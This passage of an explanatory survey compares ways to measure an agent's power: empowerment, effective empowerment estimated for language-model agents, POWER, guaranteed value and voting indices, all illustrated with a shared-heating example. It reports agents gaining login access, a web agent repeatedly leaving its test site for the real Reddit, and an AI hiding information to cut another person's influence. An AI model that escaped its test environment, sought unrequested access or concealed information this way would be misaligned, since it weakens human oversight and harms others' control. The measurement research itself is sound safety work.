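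The horizon n sets how many steps ahead influence is measured. If the valve could move only one notch a day, then from 18 degrees A could reach three temperatures after one day, which gives 1.58 bits, and all four after two days. Longer horizons would add nothing. Klyubin and colleagues report that in a uniform grid world empowerment grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, but jumps when an object the agent can manipulate comes within reach. A horizon that is too short misses slow effects, so with a horizon of one day, someone sowing wheat would be measured as having no capacity to affect the harvest.

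Definitions also differ in whether the output is the last state or the whole record of states. With the ordinary valve, A has 2 bits at any horizon if only the last temperature counts, but 6 bits over three days if all three temperatures count. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole record and let each action depend on what has happened so far, whereas the earlier papers fix the sequence of actions in advance. Two figures are comparable only if their definitions match on both points.

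### Finding the maximum

Using every action equally often does not always achieve the capacity. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best distribution by repeated adjustment:

1. Start with any distribution that uses every action, and work out the resulting distribution q over later states.
2. Score each action by how far its own results differ from q, using D(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂[p(s′|a)/q(s′)].
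3. Multiply each action's probability by 2^D(a), rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and go back to the first step.

With B opening the window at random, the first round goes as follows.

| Valve setting | Starting probability | Score (bits) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 1.42 | 29% |
| 18 | 25% | 0.71 | 18% |
| 20 | 25% | 1.00 | 22% |
| 22 | 25% | 1.50 | 31% |

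This raises the information from 1.16 to 1.21 bits. Further rounds raise it to 1.27 bits, with the valve set to 16 on 41% of days, to 20 on 29%, to 22 on 29%, and never to 18. The 18 setting is not used because other settings can also produce both of its results, 16 and 18 degrees, so it is easily confused with them.

In every round, the true capacity lies between the current information and the highest score, so the error is at most the gap between them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used a check of this kind when they computed the capacity of 50,000 randomly generated states, 50 in each of 1,000 environments. Every state had eight actions and five possible outcomes. The average capacity was 0.585 bits, compared with 2.32 bits for five perfectly reliable outcomes, because most actions could lead to several outcomes.

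The algorithm needs the probability of every result of every sequence of actions, and A has over a million possible sequences of ten daily settings. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the method as too slow for a robot acting in real time, and researchers have developed many approximations. In the one that Belikov explains, a model learns to use the states before and after an action to guess which action the agent took. The better the guesses, the more information the states carry about the action. This gives a lower bound on the capacity, which is less useful than an upper bound to anyone worried about an AI system, because the system may be able to do more than the estimate indicates.

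### Capacity depends on the other agents

A's capacity fell from 2 bits to 1.27 when B began opening the window at random, although A and the valve had not changed. The table gives each agent's capacity under different behaviour by the other, when neither can see the other's choice that day.

| Agent | What the other agent does | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A | B keeps the window shut | 2 |
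| A | B keeps the window open | 1.58 |
| A | B opens the window on half of all days, at random | 1.27 |
| B | A keeps the valve at 18 | 1 |
| B | A keeps the valve at 16 | 0 |
| B | A picks one of the four settings at random each day | 0.16 |
| B | A's controller cancels the effect of the window | 0 |

With the valve at 18, B can choose between 18 and 16 degrees, so B's capacity is 1 bit. When the controller cancels the window's effect, B loses all of that capacity, although nobody has touched the window. The section on how serving one person can take away others' influence discusses this kind of loss.

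A's 2 bits and B's 1 bit each assume that the other agent keeps its action fixed. If B sends its full bit by opening the window at random on half of all days, A can send only 1.27 bits. If A sends its full 2 bits by using all four settings equally often, B can send only 0.16 bits, because a cold room could mean an open window or a low valve. Each agent's influence is noise to the other, so adding their capacities gives a total they could not reach at the same time.

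Some of this loss comes from B not knowing the valve setting. Calculated separately for each setting, B's capacity is 0 bits at 16 and 1 bit at each of the other three, an average of 0.75 bits. Klyubin and colleagues prove that taking the situation into account never lowers the average capacity. An AI system that hid the valve setting from B could therefore reduce B's influence without changing what the window does.

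Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build this dependence into their definition, which measures a person's capacity under a stated robot policy. They also show that a robot could serve someone badly by maximising this capacity. In their example, the person has three steps, and the robot can enable one of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so the capacity is 3 × log₂8 = 9 bits. The second lets the person reach any one of four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none. That makes 13 possible courses of events, so the capacity is log₂13 ≈ 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised capacity would choose the switches, and the person would reach none of the goals.

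The same problem arises with B in the room. B's capacity is 1 bit whether the valve is at 18 or 22, but at 22 the tenant who likes 18 degrees can choose only between 22 and 20. Distinguishing these cases requires a measure that includes goals, such as POWER.

### One word for two quantities

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure something different, which they call effective empowerment. They keep the agent's actual policy π and drop the maximum:

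E(π) = average over visited states s of I(A; S* | s), with A chosen by π

Here S* is the state a random number of steps later. A lag of k steps has probability (1 − γ)γ^k, so a γ closer to 1 gives more weight to distant effects. Belikov calls the one-step version on-policy empowerment. The capacity, which is its upper limit, depends on the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, but not on the policy.

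Suppose the window is shut and A tosses a coin each day to choose between 18 and 22. Its effective empowerment is 1 bit and its capacity is 2 bits. If A instead sets the valve to 22 every day, its effective empowerment is zero, the same as if it left the valve at 18, even though the room is 4 degrees warmer than in the baseline. Effective empowerment therefore doesn't measure how far an agent has moved the world from a baseline. It depends on an agent's actions only insofar as they vary, so it is zero for any agent that always does the same thing in the same state, even if that action is drastic.

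A purposeful agent can still score well if its purpose varies. If four tenants who prefer different temperatures take turns instructing A, and A always obeys, an observer who doesn't know whose turn it is sees A use all four settings, so A scores 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue similarly that a person who pursues a known goal by a fixed method generates no information in this sense, but does generate information when observed over many unknown goals.

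Many papers use "empowerment" for either quantity. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) defines it as the maximum over policies. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) introduces it as the mutual information between a sequence of actions and a later observation, without mentioning a maximum at that point. Song and colleagues define effective empowerment carefully, then mostly shorten it to "empowerment".

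The shorter name, "empowerment", can lead readers to make two mistakes. The first is to read it as capacity. Song and colleagues report that stronger language models have more empowerment than weaker ones in the same environment. That would be impossible if empowerment meant capacity, because two models with the same browser and the same permitted actions have the same capacity. The second, more dangerous mistake is to take a low score as evidence that an agent could not do much. An agent with full access to a company's servers would score near zero if it had so far only read the company's email in a fixed order.

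The paper also uses both meanings in one comparison. Song and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate empowerment from a description of each state, and found that it overestimated by a factor of 10 to 25. But the prompt defined empowerment as the maximum and asked for a score from 0 to 10, while the comparison figures were effective empowerment in bits. This mismatch may explain at least part of the gap.

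### Estimating effective empowerment from text

When there are few states, counting how often each action led to each later state gives an estimate of effective empowerment. This doesn't work when states are described in text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state but are counted as two. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, uses a language model to turn each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same state get similar lists.

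A neural network then learns to pick out the observation that actually came later from a batch of 256, in which the others come from elsewhere in the data. It does this once with only the current observation and once with the action as well. Its two scores for the correct answer approximate log-probabilities, and their difference approximates

log [ P(later observation | current observation, action) / P(later observation | current observation) ]

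EELMA's estimate is the average of this difference. It measures how much knowing the action helps identify what came later. Nobody has to specify a goal or a reward, and for web browsing the training added only about 5% to the resources used to collect the runs. The approximation is exact only with perfect training and an unlimited number of wrong answers to choose from, so real estimates can be biased.

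Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in two games where they could calculate effective empowerment directly. In one, an agent moved around a small grid with boxes. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moved four disks between three rods. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the calculated values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means that both put the states in the same order. The scores also made sense. An agent shut in by boxes it could not move scored low, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored higher still.

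The evidence on varied wording is mixed. When a small language model rephrased the observations, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits in the grid and 0.13 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 bits for simple counting. But in the appendix, the average score for the Tower of Hanoi is 0.295 bits by direct calculation and only 0.025 bits by EELMA on the rephrased text. That gap is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.13 bits, and the appendix describes the result as a substantial degradation.

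In the same games, Song and colleagues computed the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. As they added boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the capacity, and their rewards fell too. Removing the prompt's instruction to reason step by step did not change what an agent in that position could have done, but it cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

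### Does it track ability?

Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a stand-in for general ability. Their theoretical argument assumes, among other things, that rewards are spread evenly over states, so an agent that can steer towards many different states should do well on average across goals. To test the idea on realistic tasks, they used WebArena, a benchmark in which agents browse websites modelled on real ones.

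Estimated empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward in three of the four domains (GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin), but no clear relationship with it in Shopping. A typical Shopping task was to find the price range of a printer, and Song and colleagues suggest that the agents struggled with reasoning about prices rather than with navigating the site.

Each of these correlations is based on only four models, and the reward is discounted, so it favours short routes. On Reddit, o3 had the highest completion rate, at 17% of its tasks against 14% for GPT-4o and 5% for GPT-4o-mini, but the lowest estimated empowerment of the three. It took more steps than GPT-4o to finish.

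The correlation weakens when the domains are pooled. It is 0.39 across the 16 combinations of model and domain in WebArena. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where agents call software tools, it is 0.71, but across only six combinations. With so few points, correlations this far from zero would occur by chance more than one time in ten. They still compare well with the correlations for simpler measures. For example, the variety of states an agent visited had a correlation of 0.16 with reward in WebArena and −0.71 in τ-bench, where weaker agents produced more varied behaviour.

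All the models are old by now, with none newer than the first half of 2025. The games used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. WebArena used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and τ-bench used three sizes of Qwen2.5. The agents in WebArena failed most of their tasks, so their results are weak evidence about agents that usually succeed.

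### Logging in

For safety, a more interesting use is to find the moments when an agent gains control. Song and colleagues changed the Shopping Admin site so that the agent, instead of being logged in automatically, had to find a username and password on another page and enter them. GPT-4o with a memory of one step succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182.

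Averaged by run, typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The estimator gave valid details the higher score even though nobody had labelled the logins and nothing in the benchmark rewarded logging in. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, though the agent had typed an invalid username only 22 times. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative scores are approximation errors, and the order of the scores is more trustworthy than their size.

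Song and colleagues present this as a case study in power-seeking, but the task required the agent to log in, and the prompt in their appendix lists the page with the passwords. The experiment therefore tests whether EELMA can detect a gain in access. EELMA has not been tested on an agent that seeks access without being asked to, although the score does not depend on why the agent gains access.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

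Qwen2.5 did badly on the Reddit tasks, yet its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of 106 runs it had left the test site for outside addresses, most often the real Reddit. The score overstated the agent's ability, but it was arguably right as a measure of influence, because an agent that leaves its test environment can reach more states than one that stays inside. An overseer would want to know that the agent had left.

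The results from the retail half of τ-bench are harder to defend, because the smallest models scored highest. The models passed only 3–7% of the tasks, and the smaller ones invented tool calls. Different invalid calls produced different error messages, so the action carried much information about the next observation. In the airline half, where pass rates were 28–34%, the scores followed the order of the rewards, at 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits from the smallest model to the largest. The pooled figure of 0.71 combines the two halves.

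Mutual information treats an error message and a deleted database as two different labels, just as it treats 18 and 22 degrees, regardless of how much each matters. Restricting the states to things that matter would remove the error messages, but someone would then have to decide what matters, and the method was appealing because it didn't require that decision.

Song and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure does not capture indirect influence on what other agents believe, decide and do. Suppose A sends B a message claiming that fresh air in winter is bad for the lungs, and a week later B stops opening the window. No temperature changes on the day of the message, so an estimate based on the next day's temperature scores the message as zero.

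## How well an agent could get what it might want

Another way to measure an agent's capacity for influence is to average how well it could do at each of many goals it might have. Unlike a figure in bits, this average takes into account what the agent might want to do with its options.

### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do this with a measure they call POWER, in capitals to separate it from the everyday word. They start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal here is a reward function R, which gives a number to each state. V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from state s if it pursued R as well as possible. For a distribution D over reward functions,

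POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a total into an average per period. For example, if γ = 0.9, an agent stuck forever in a state with reward r collects a discounted total of 10r. Subtracting r leaves 9r, and multiplying by 1/9 gives r.

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The stuck agent has a POWER of 1/2, which is the average reward. An agent that can choose between states has more POWER because it can pick the one with the highest reward.

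In the simplest version of the room, each agent acts once and only the resulting temperature counts, which is what the formula gives as γ approaches 0. If an agent can reliably bring about k different temperatures, all k rewards are below x with probability x^k, so the highest of them averages

∫₀¹ (1 − x^k) dx = k/(k + 1)

With the window shut, A can bring about all four temperatures, so its POWER is 4/5. With the valve at 18, B can choose between 18 and 16, so its POWER is 2/3. When A's controller cancels the effect of the window, B can get only one temperature, and its POWER falls to 1/2. The table lists these figures beside the capacities from the last section.

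| Agent | What the other agent does | Capacity (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B keeps the window shut | 2 | 0.80 |
| A | B keeps the window open | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| A | B opens the window on half of all days, at random | 1.27 | 0.70 |
| B | A keeps the valve at 18 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | A picks one of the four settings at random each day, unseen by B | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| B | A keeps the valve at 16 | 0 | 0.50 |
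| B | A's controller cancels the effect of the window | 0 | 0.50 |

Both measures put the situations in the same order, but for different reasons. When B opens the window at random, the POWER calculation includes the 18 setting, which the calculation of A's capacity left out. That setting gives 18 degrees on half of the days and 16 on the rest, so it is the best choice for anyone who likes 18 best and 16 second best. The value of extra options also falls much faster under POWER. Capacity rises by one bit whenever the number of reliable outcomes doubles, while going from 99 outcomes to 100 raises POWER by only 0.0001.

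Over longer periods, POWER also depends on whether an agent can stay in a state it reaches. Suppose the valve is at 18 and B's window always falls shut the day after B opens it. B can stay at 18 forever but can have 16 only every other day. For a case with this structure, Turner and colleagues calculate POWER as (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.59, compared with 0.67 for a window that stays open.

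POWER also falls when an agent loses options. If A's valve has a ratchet, so that A can turn it up but never down, A's POWER is 3/4 at 18 degrees, 2/3 at 20 and 1/2 at 22. Without the ratchet, it is 4/5 at every temperature. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. A patient agent, with γ close to 1, therefore gains or loses very little POWER from a move it can undo in one step.

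POWER measures how well an agent could still achieve a range of goals, on average. Attainable utility preservation also uses the agent's ability to achieve different goals, but measures how much that ability changes. It adds up the sizes of the gains and losses for each goal, so they don't cancel as they would in an average.

POWER assumes that the agent pursues each goal perfectly, although an appendix to the paper relaxes this assumption. Like capacity, POWER describes what an ideal agent could do in A's position, which A itself might lack the skill to do.

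### Which goals to count

With independent random rewards, the temperatures are again interchangeable. B's POWER is 2/3 whether the valve is at 18 or 22, so this version of POWER, like capacity, cannot distinguish the two cases.

The distribution over goals separates them. Suppose it puts all its weight on the tenant who likes 18 best. B's POWER is then 1 with the valve at 18, 0.5 with the valve at 22 and 0 under the controller that holds the room at 22. If all the weight is instead on the tenant who likes 22 best, with a utility of 1 at 22 degrees, 0.5 at 20 and 0 at 18 and 16, B's POWER is 0 with the valve at 18 and 1 under the controller. The ranking has reversed, and B gets the highest possible score under the controller, where it has no say. Turner and colleagues point out the same problem in their example, where a suitable distribution gives the most POWER to a state that the agent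 can never leave.

They compare states across many distributions. For any distribution, they rearrange which states get which rewards in every possible way, then count how many rearrangements give each of two states more POWER than the other. If one temperature is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing, there are four rearrangements, one for each temperature. The working window with the valve at 18 has more POWER when the valued temperature is 16 or 18, the controller has more when it is 22, and the two tie when it is 20, so the window wins two to one.

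Turner and colleagues prove that a state never loses such a vote if its possible futures include a copy of the other state's possible futures, with the states relabelled. This holds for every distribution with bounded rewards. They use related arguments to show that optimal agents tend to seek power. A later section discusses this result and criticisms of it.

The vote gives every rearrangement equal weight, although some may be much more likely than others, according to a footnote in the paper. Real tenants' preferences usually vary smoothly with temperature. Someone who loves 22 degrees probably prefers 20 to 18, and hardly anybody loves 16 and 20 but hates 18. When rewards are drawn independently at random, that last preference is as likely as any other.

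The distribution also determines which differences between states matter. Suppose the controller cancels the window, but B gets a switch that turns the lamp from white to red. If every combination of temperature and colour has its own random reward, B can choose between two outcomes and is back at 2/3, so by this measure the lamp fully makes up for losing the window. If the rewards depend only on temperature, the switch adds nothing and B stays at 1/2. Someone has to choose between these distributions without help from the mathematics.

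### Comparing whole sets of futures

Oberman first compares an agent's power in different states without using a distribution. Each policy the agent could follow from state x has a record of the share of discounted time the agent would spend taking each action in each state. Together, these records form ℱ(x), the set of futures the agent can bring about from x. An agent is at least as powerful in x as in x′ if ℱ(x) contains everything in ℱ(x′).

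The set ℱ(x) includes every future in ℱ(x′) exactly when the agent could do at least as well from x as from x′ under every possible utility function. If ℱ(x) includes all of ℱ(x′), the agent could do at least as well from x because having more options never makes it do worse. If ℱ(x) lacks some future in ℱ(x′), some utility function values that future above everything in ℱ(x), because sets of this kind are convex (they have no dents or holes).

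In the one-step room, A can bring about all four temperatures with the window shut but only 16, 18 and 20 with it open, so A is more powerful with it shut, whatever anyone's goals are. Similarly, B is more powerful with the valve at 18 than at 16. Capacity and POWER never fall when the set of futures grows, and any measure with this property must agree with these rankings. The two can disagree only about pairs that the order leaves unranked.

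Unfortunately, in most of the interesting comparisons, neither set of options contains the other. For example, B can have 18 or 16 degrees with the valve at 18, and 22 or 20 with the valve at 22. Even the controller that cancels the window's effect does not count as a loss for B compared with a valve at 18 and a working window, because it provides 22 degrees, which B could not have had before. It does count as a loss compared with a valve at 22 and a working window, because B could then have 22 or 20 and can now have only 22.

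I find this order useful even though it leaves some pairs of situations unranked. If it ranks one situation above another, the result can't be due to a convenient choice of goals. Giving each situation a single number requires a further assumption wherever the order leaves a pair unranked.

### What a person can guarantee

To get a number, Oberman replaces the distribution over goals with a worst case over what the other party does. A person's guaranteed value under a utility function u is

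W_u(x) = max_π min_σ V_u^{π,σ}(x)

where π is the person's policy, σ is the other party's and V is the person's value when they follow both. The person chooses the policy whose worst result is best. Oberman sets this up for a person whose AI adviser partly steers what they do, a model that a later section describes, but the definition carries over directly to the room. The table shows what the tenant who likes 18 degrees best gets from each choice.

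| B's choice | Valve at 16 | Valve at 18 | Valve at 20 | Valve at 22 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window shut | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Window open | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This tenant can guarantee 0.5 by opening the window. The guarantee is 0 against the controller that holds the room at 22. The tenant who likes 22 best can guarantee nothing even with a working window, since A could set the valve to 16.

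The order of moves affects the guarantee. Suppose U, the tenant A works for, also likes 18 best. Any fixed setting guarantees U at most 0.5. If A tosses a coin to choose between 18 and 20, and B has to choose without seeing the result, U can expect 0.75 whatever B does. If A can see the window before it sets the valve, the guarantee is 1, because A can then always reach 18 degrees. Anyone reporting a worst-case figure therefore needs to state what each agent knows when it acts, as with capacity.

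Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power. It should not depend on a distribution over goals, and it should track steering instead of luck. It should be zero when an adviser's messages have no effect and reach its maximum when the person always complies. Finally, a loss of power should be expressible as a difference between two values. He argues that POWER fails the first two conditions, since a state that gives the agent high reward whatever it does has high POWER without any steering. The stuck agent with a POWER of 1/2 is a mild example. He thinks empowerment meets the first two but fails the last, because a loss in bits does not measure how much worse a person can now do by their own standards.

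For the AI system, he replaces guaranteed value with the largest total variation distance the system could create between the course of events and what would have happened without it. This counts the ability to cause damage as power, which he thinks is right for measuring a threat but wrong for measuring a person's welfare. In the room example, with a baseline of 18 degrees, A scores 1 because it could hold the temperature at 22, and B also scores 1 because it could hold the temperature at 16 by leaving the window open. Total variation ignores how far apart the temperatures are, so the scores don't reflect that A can move the room further from the baseline.

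A worst case can also be too pessimistic to be informative. If A could shut off the heat and bring the room down to 5 degrees, which the tenant values at 0, the guarantee would be 0 with or without a window. The controller that cancels the window would then take nothing away by this measure, even if A would never shut off the heat. Leaving that action out gives a more sensible number, but requires a judgement about what A might do.

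Reducing guaranteed value to a single number also requires the person's actual utility function. The full definition lists W_u for every u, so it leaves some pairs unranked, as the dominance order (the comparison by sets of futures) does. Heitzig and Potham instead propose a metric of human power intended as an objective for AI systems, which the section on serving one person at others' cost explains. Political scientists argued for years, mostly using examples about voting, over whether a measure that uses what people really want is still a measure of power.

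### Power in a vote

Suppose three flats share the heating and vote on whether to turn the valve up from 18 to 22, with two votes needed. How much power does each flat have? A voter is decisive if changing their vote would change the result. The Penrose–Banzhaf index is the proportion of the other voters' possible vote combinations for which this is true. Grabisch and Rusinowska (2009), in *Measuring influence in command games*, give the formula for its absolute version:

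Bz_k = (1/2^(n−1)) Σ_{S∋k} [v(S) − v(S∖k)]

Here n is the number of voters, S is a group of voters that includes k, and v(S) is 1 if the proposal passes when exactly the members of S vote for it and 0 otherwise. For any one flat, the other two can vote in four ways, and that flat is decisive in the two where they disagree. Each flat's index is therefore 1/2.

If the other two flats vote at random, the proposal passes with probability 3/4 when the third votes yes and 1/4 when it votes no. The difference is 1/2, which equals the index. The index is therefore the causal effect of one flat's vote on the probability that the proposal passes when the others vote at random. It is also the total variation distance between the two distributions over results.

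The Shapley–Shubik index uses a different way of averaging. Kurz's *Influence in Systems with Convex Decisions* explains it with a roll call in which voters announce their votes in random order. A voter's index is the probability that their vote settles the result, so three equal voters each get 1/3. The Penrose–Banzhaf index instead assumes the voter always votes last.

The two indices differ more when voters have different weights. Suppose one flat has two votes, the other two have one each, and three votes are needed. The large flat is decisive unless both small flats vote no, so its Penrose–Banzhaf index is 3/4, and each small flat has 1/4. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The Shapley–Shubik index gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, because the large flat settles the result in four of the six possible orders. Both indices give the large flat more than half the power, although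 it has only half the votes.

Weights can also mislead in the other direction. Kurz describes a body whose four members have 5, 4, 3 and 1 votes, where a proposal needs 7 votes to pass. Any two of the first three members can pass a proposal, but none of them can pass one with only the last member's help. The first three therefore have equal power, and the last has none.

Neither index uses anyone's preferences, but both depend on the probabilities assigned to other people's votes. If all four combinations of votes by the other two flats are equally likely, the third is decisive half the time. If the number of yes votes among them is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, it is decisive a third of the time, which is the Shapley–Shubik figure. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis make a related objection to using power indices for the European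 Union. They argue that if one treats all states of the world as equally likely, the conclusions depend heavily on how one divides the world into states, which was also the problem with POWER in the example of B's lamp.

### Inclinations and the wish for the opposite

The Hoede–Bakker index starts from what voters are inclined to do before they influence each other. In *A model of influence in a social network*, Grabisch and Rusinowska (2010) illustrate it with a mother, a father and a child who decide by majority whether to go on a bicycle trip. The child goes along with the parents if they agree and otherwise follows its own inclination.

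Write i for a list of everyone's inclinations, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, and g(i) for the decision the group reaches after any influence among its members. The generalised index for person k is then

(1/2ⁿ) [Σ_{i: i_k=+1} g(i) − Σ_{i: i_k=−1} g(i)]

If the child is inclined to go, the family goes in three of the four possible cases, so the first sum is 3 − 1 = 2. If the child is inclined to stay, the family stays in three of the four, so the second sum is 1 − 3 = −2. The child's index is (2 − (−2))/8 = 1/2. Each parent's index is also 1/2.

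The child and both parents have the same index, even though the child never affects a parent's vote and the parents overrule the child's inclination whenever they both disagree with it. The indices are equal because the child changes its vote only when it would have lost anyway. Grabisch and Rusinowska conclude that the index does not show who influences whom, and they define separate indices to measure this. One measures how often a group's shared inclination wins over someone inclined the other way. It is 1 for the two parents acting on the child, 1/2 for either parent alone, and 0 for the child acting on a parent.

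Grabisch and Rusinowska (2007) also note in *Influence Indices* that, if all lists of inclinations are equally likely, the generalised index equals the probability that the group decides as the person was inclined, minus the probability that it doesn't. For the child, that is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Someone whose inclination makes no difference gets their way half the time and scores 0, whereas POWER gives 1/2 to an agent with no choice.

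Success minus failure measures influence only if inclinations are independent. A fourth person without a vote who always wants whatever the family decides would get their way every time, so their success minus failure would be 1, even though they have no influence.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1972 account of power handles this case by considering what would happen if the person wanted something else. Roughly, someone has power over an issue if they would get an outcome if they wanted it, and the opposite outcome if they wanted that instead. The fourth family member fails this test, because the family would have gone cycling without them if they had wanted to stay at home. The tenants in the room also differ on this test. With the valve at 18, B has power over whether the room is at 16 degrees, because B can open the window or leave it shut. Under the controller, the tenant who likes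 22 degrees gets 22, but lacks power over the temperature because they would have got 22 even if they had wanted a cooler room.

Goldman's account refers to preferences without depending on the ones a person actually has. POWER similarly averages over many goals, but it lacks the second half of Goldman's test, so it counts outcomes that would have happened anyway toward an agent's power.

Cases where one agent defers to another's wishes are awkward for Goldman, however. Suppose A asks B each morning which temperature B would like, and always provides it. B would get 18 after wishing for 18, and 22 after wishing for 22, so B seems to have complete power over the temperature. But B's wishes work only as long as A goes on honouring them. B's guaranteed value takes into account the possibility that A stops, so A's attentiveness does not raise it.

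### The dispute over preference-based power

The argument about actual preferences began in 1999, when Garrett and Tsebelis complained in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* that power indices either ignored what the actors wanted or included it in ways that gave unstable and misleading results. In the same year, Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt proposed a "strategic power index" based on game theory. They start with the actors' preferred policies and the rules for making proposals, work out what the actors would do, and treat an actor as powerful if the outcomes are, on average, close to what that actor wants.

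Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reject measures of power that depend on preferences. They define power as a generic "ability to affect outcomes" and distinguish a game form from a game. A game form lists the players, their available strategies and the outcome of each combination of strategies. A game adds the players' preferences. The table of temperatures for each valve setting and window position is a game form, and it becomes a game when the tenants' utilities are added. Braham and Holler claim that power is a property of the game form alone.

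Their argument, as Napel and Widgrén quote it, compares power to properties like solubility and flammability. Sugar is soluble even when dry, and a player who could have changed the outcome had power even if they didn't want to change it. On this view, what a player wants explains how they use an ability but isn't part of the ability itself. For example, B can lower the room's temperature from 18 to 16 degrees even if B hates the cold.

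Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, replied that this overlooks other people's preferences. A player can choose only among the outcomes that the others' behaviour leaves open, and rational players' behaviour depends on what they want. If A works for a tenant who insists on warmth and always sets the valve to 22, B can choose between 22 and 20. The game form also includes 16 degrees, but B can't get it unless the tenant's wishes change.

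A player's own preferences can matter in the same way if others know or suspect them. Napel and Widgrén's example is Muammar Gaddafi, then ruler of Libya. What his oil money could buy depended on what foreign governments thought he wanted to do with imported chemicals and engineering parts. Similarly, A might lock the valve cover for a tenant it expected to tamper with the heating, but leave it open for another tenant. The two tenants would have different options only because of what A believed they wanted.

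Napel and Widgrén also objected to treating power as all-or-nothing. They held that it comes in degrees, like the solubility of a salt or the potency of a carcinogen. Measuring it requires averaging over circumstances, and they see no reason to give weight to circumstances that could never arise among players who pursue their own ends. By their reasoning, an index that treats every valve setting as equally likely would be a poor guide to B's position if A never uses three of the settings.

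Napel and Widgrén also argue that there is no clear line between being unable and being unwilling. Braham and Holler would apparently change the game form for a claustrophobic person who cannot bring themselves to take a lift, but not for someone who always takes the stairs for exercise. Napel and Widgrén reply that strong aversion shades into phobia. They quote David Hume, who felt as safe from an armed enemy who feared the magistrate as from one in chains. Many constraints that look purely physical also result from earlier choices. A president has the power to veto bills whether or not he wants to use it, but he would not have it if he hadn't wanted to run for office.

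Both sides accept that power is about outcomes, not the utility someone attaches to them, and Napel and Widgrén call it problematic to treat average utility as power. They define a player's power as the expected effect of that player's behaviour on the outcome, and they use preferences only to help predict what everyone will do. *The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player* (Widgrén and Napel, 2012) likewise defines power as pivotal influence, not as getting outcomes near the player's ideal, which is often luck.

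I think this settles a good part of the dispute. Every measure of B's capacity depends on how A behaves, and A's preferences are one way to predict that. Anyone who objects to using preferences for this purpose would also have to object to using a record of A's past settings. But a measure of power shouldn't give B a higher score merely because B likes the result.

Braham and Holler are still right that predictions can go out of date. If A's tenant moves out and the next one likes the cold, a figure for B's power based on the old tenant's wishes becomes wrong, even though nobody has altered the valve or the window. A figure based on the game form would still be correct. Anyone who wants to know what might happen after an AI system receives new instructions therefore has a strong reason to calculate both figures.

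Braham and Holler (2005) answered the reply in the same journal with *Power and Preferences Again*. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) returned to the dispute in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* to defend the strategic power index, which had started much of it.

### Power and luck

An obvious objection to the strategic power index is that, when the controller holds the heated room at 22, the index would rate the tenant who likes 22 as powerful as anyone could be.

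For each version of B, the next table shows what B gets when it makes the best use of the window and what it could guarantee if A were free to choose any temperature. It also gives POWER with independent random rewards.

| What B likes best | Situation | What B gets | What B can guarantee | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 degrees | Valve at 18, window works | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 18 degrees | Valve at 22, window works | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
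| 18 degrees | Controller holds 22 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 22 degrees | Valve at 18, window works | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 22 degrees | Valve at 22, window works | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 22 degrees | Controller holds 22 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Oberman calls the gap between what a person gets and what they can guarantee a benevolence credit. The tenant who likes 18 has a credit of 0.5 when the valve is at 18, because A could make things worse but doesn't, and the tenant who likes 22 has a credit of 1 when it is at 22. Oberman's example is an adviser that only recommends what the person was going to do anyway. The person loses nothing, but as they come to rely on the adviser, what they can guarantee falls, because they could not resist if the advice changed.

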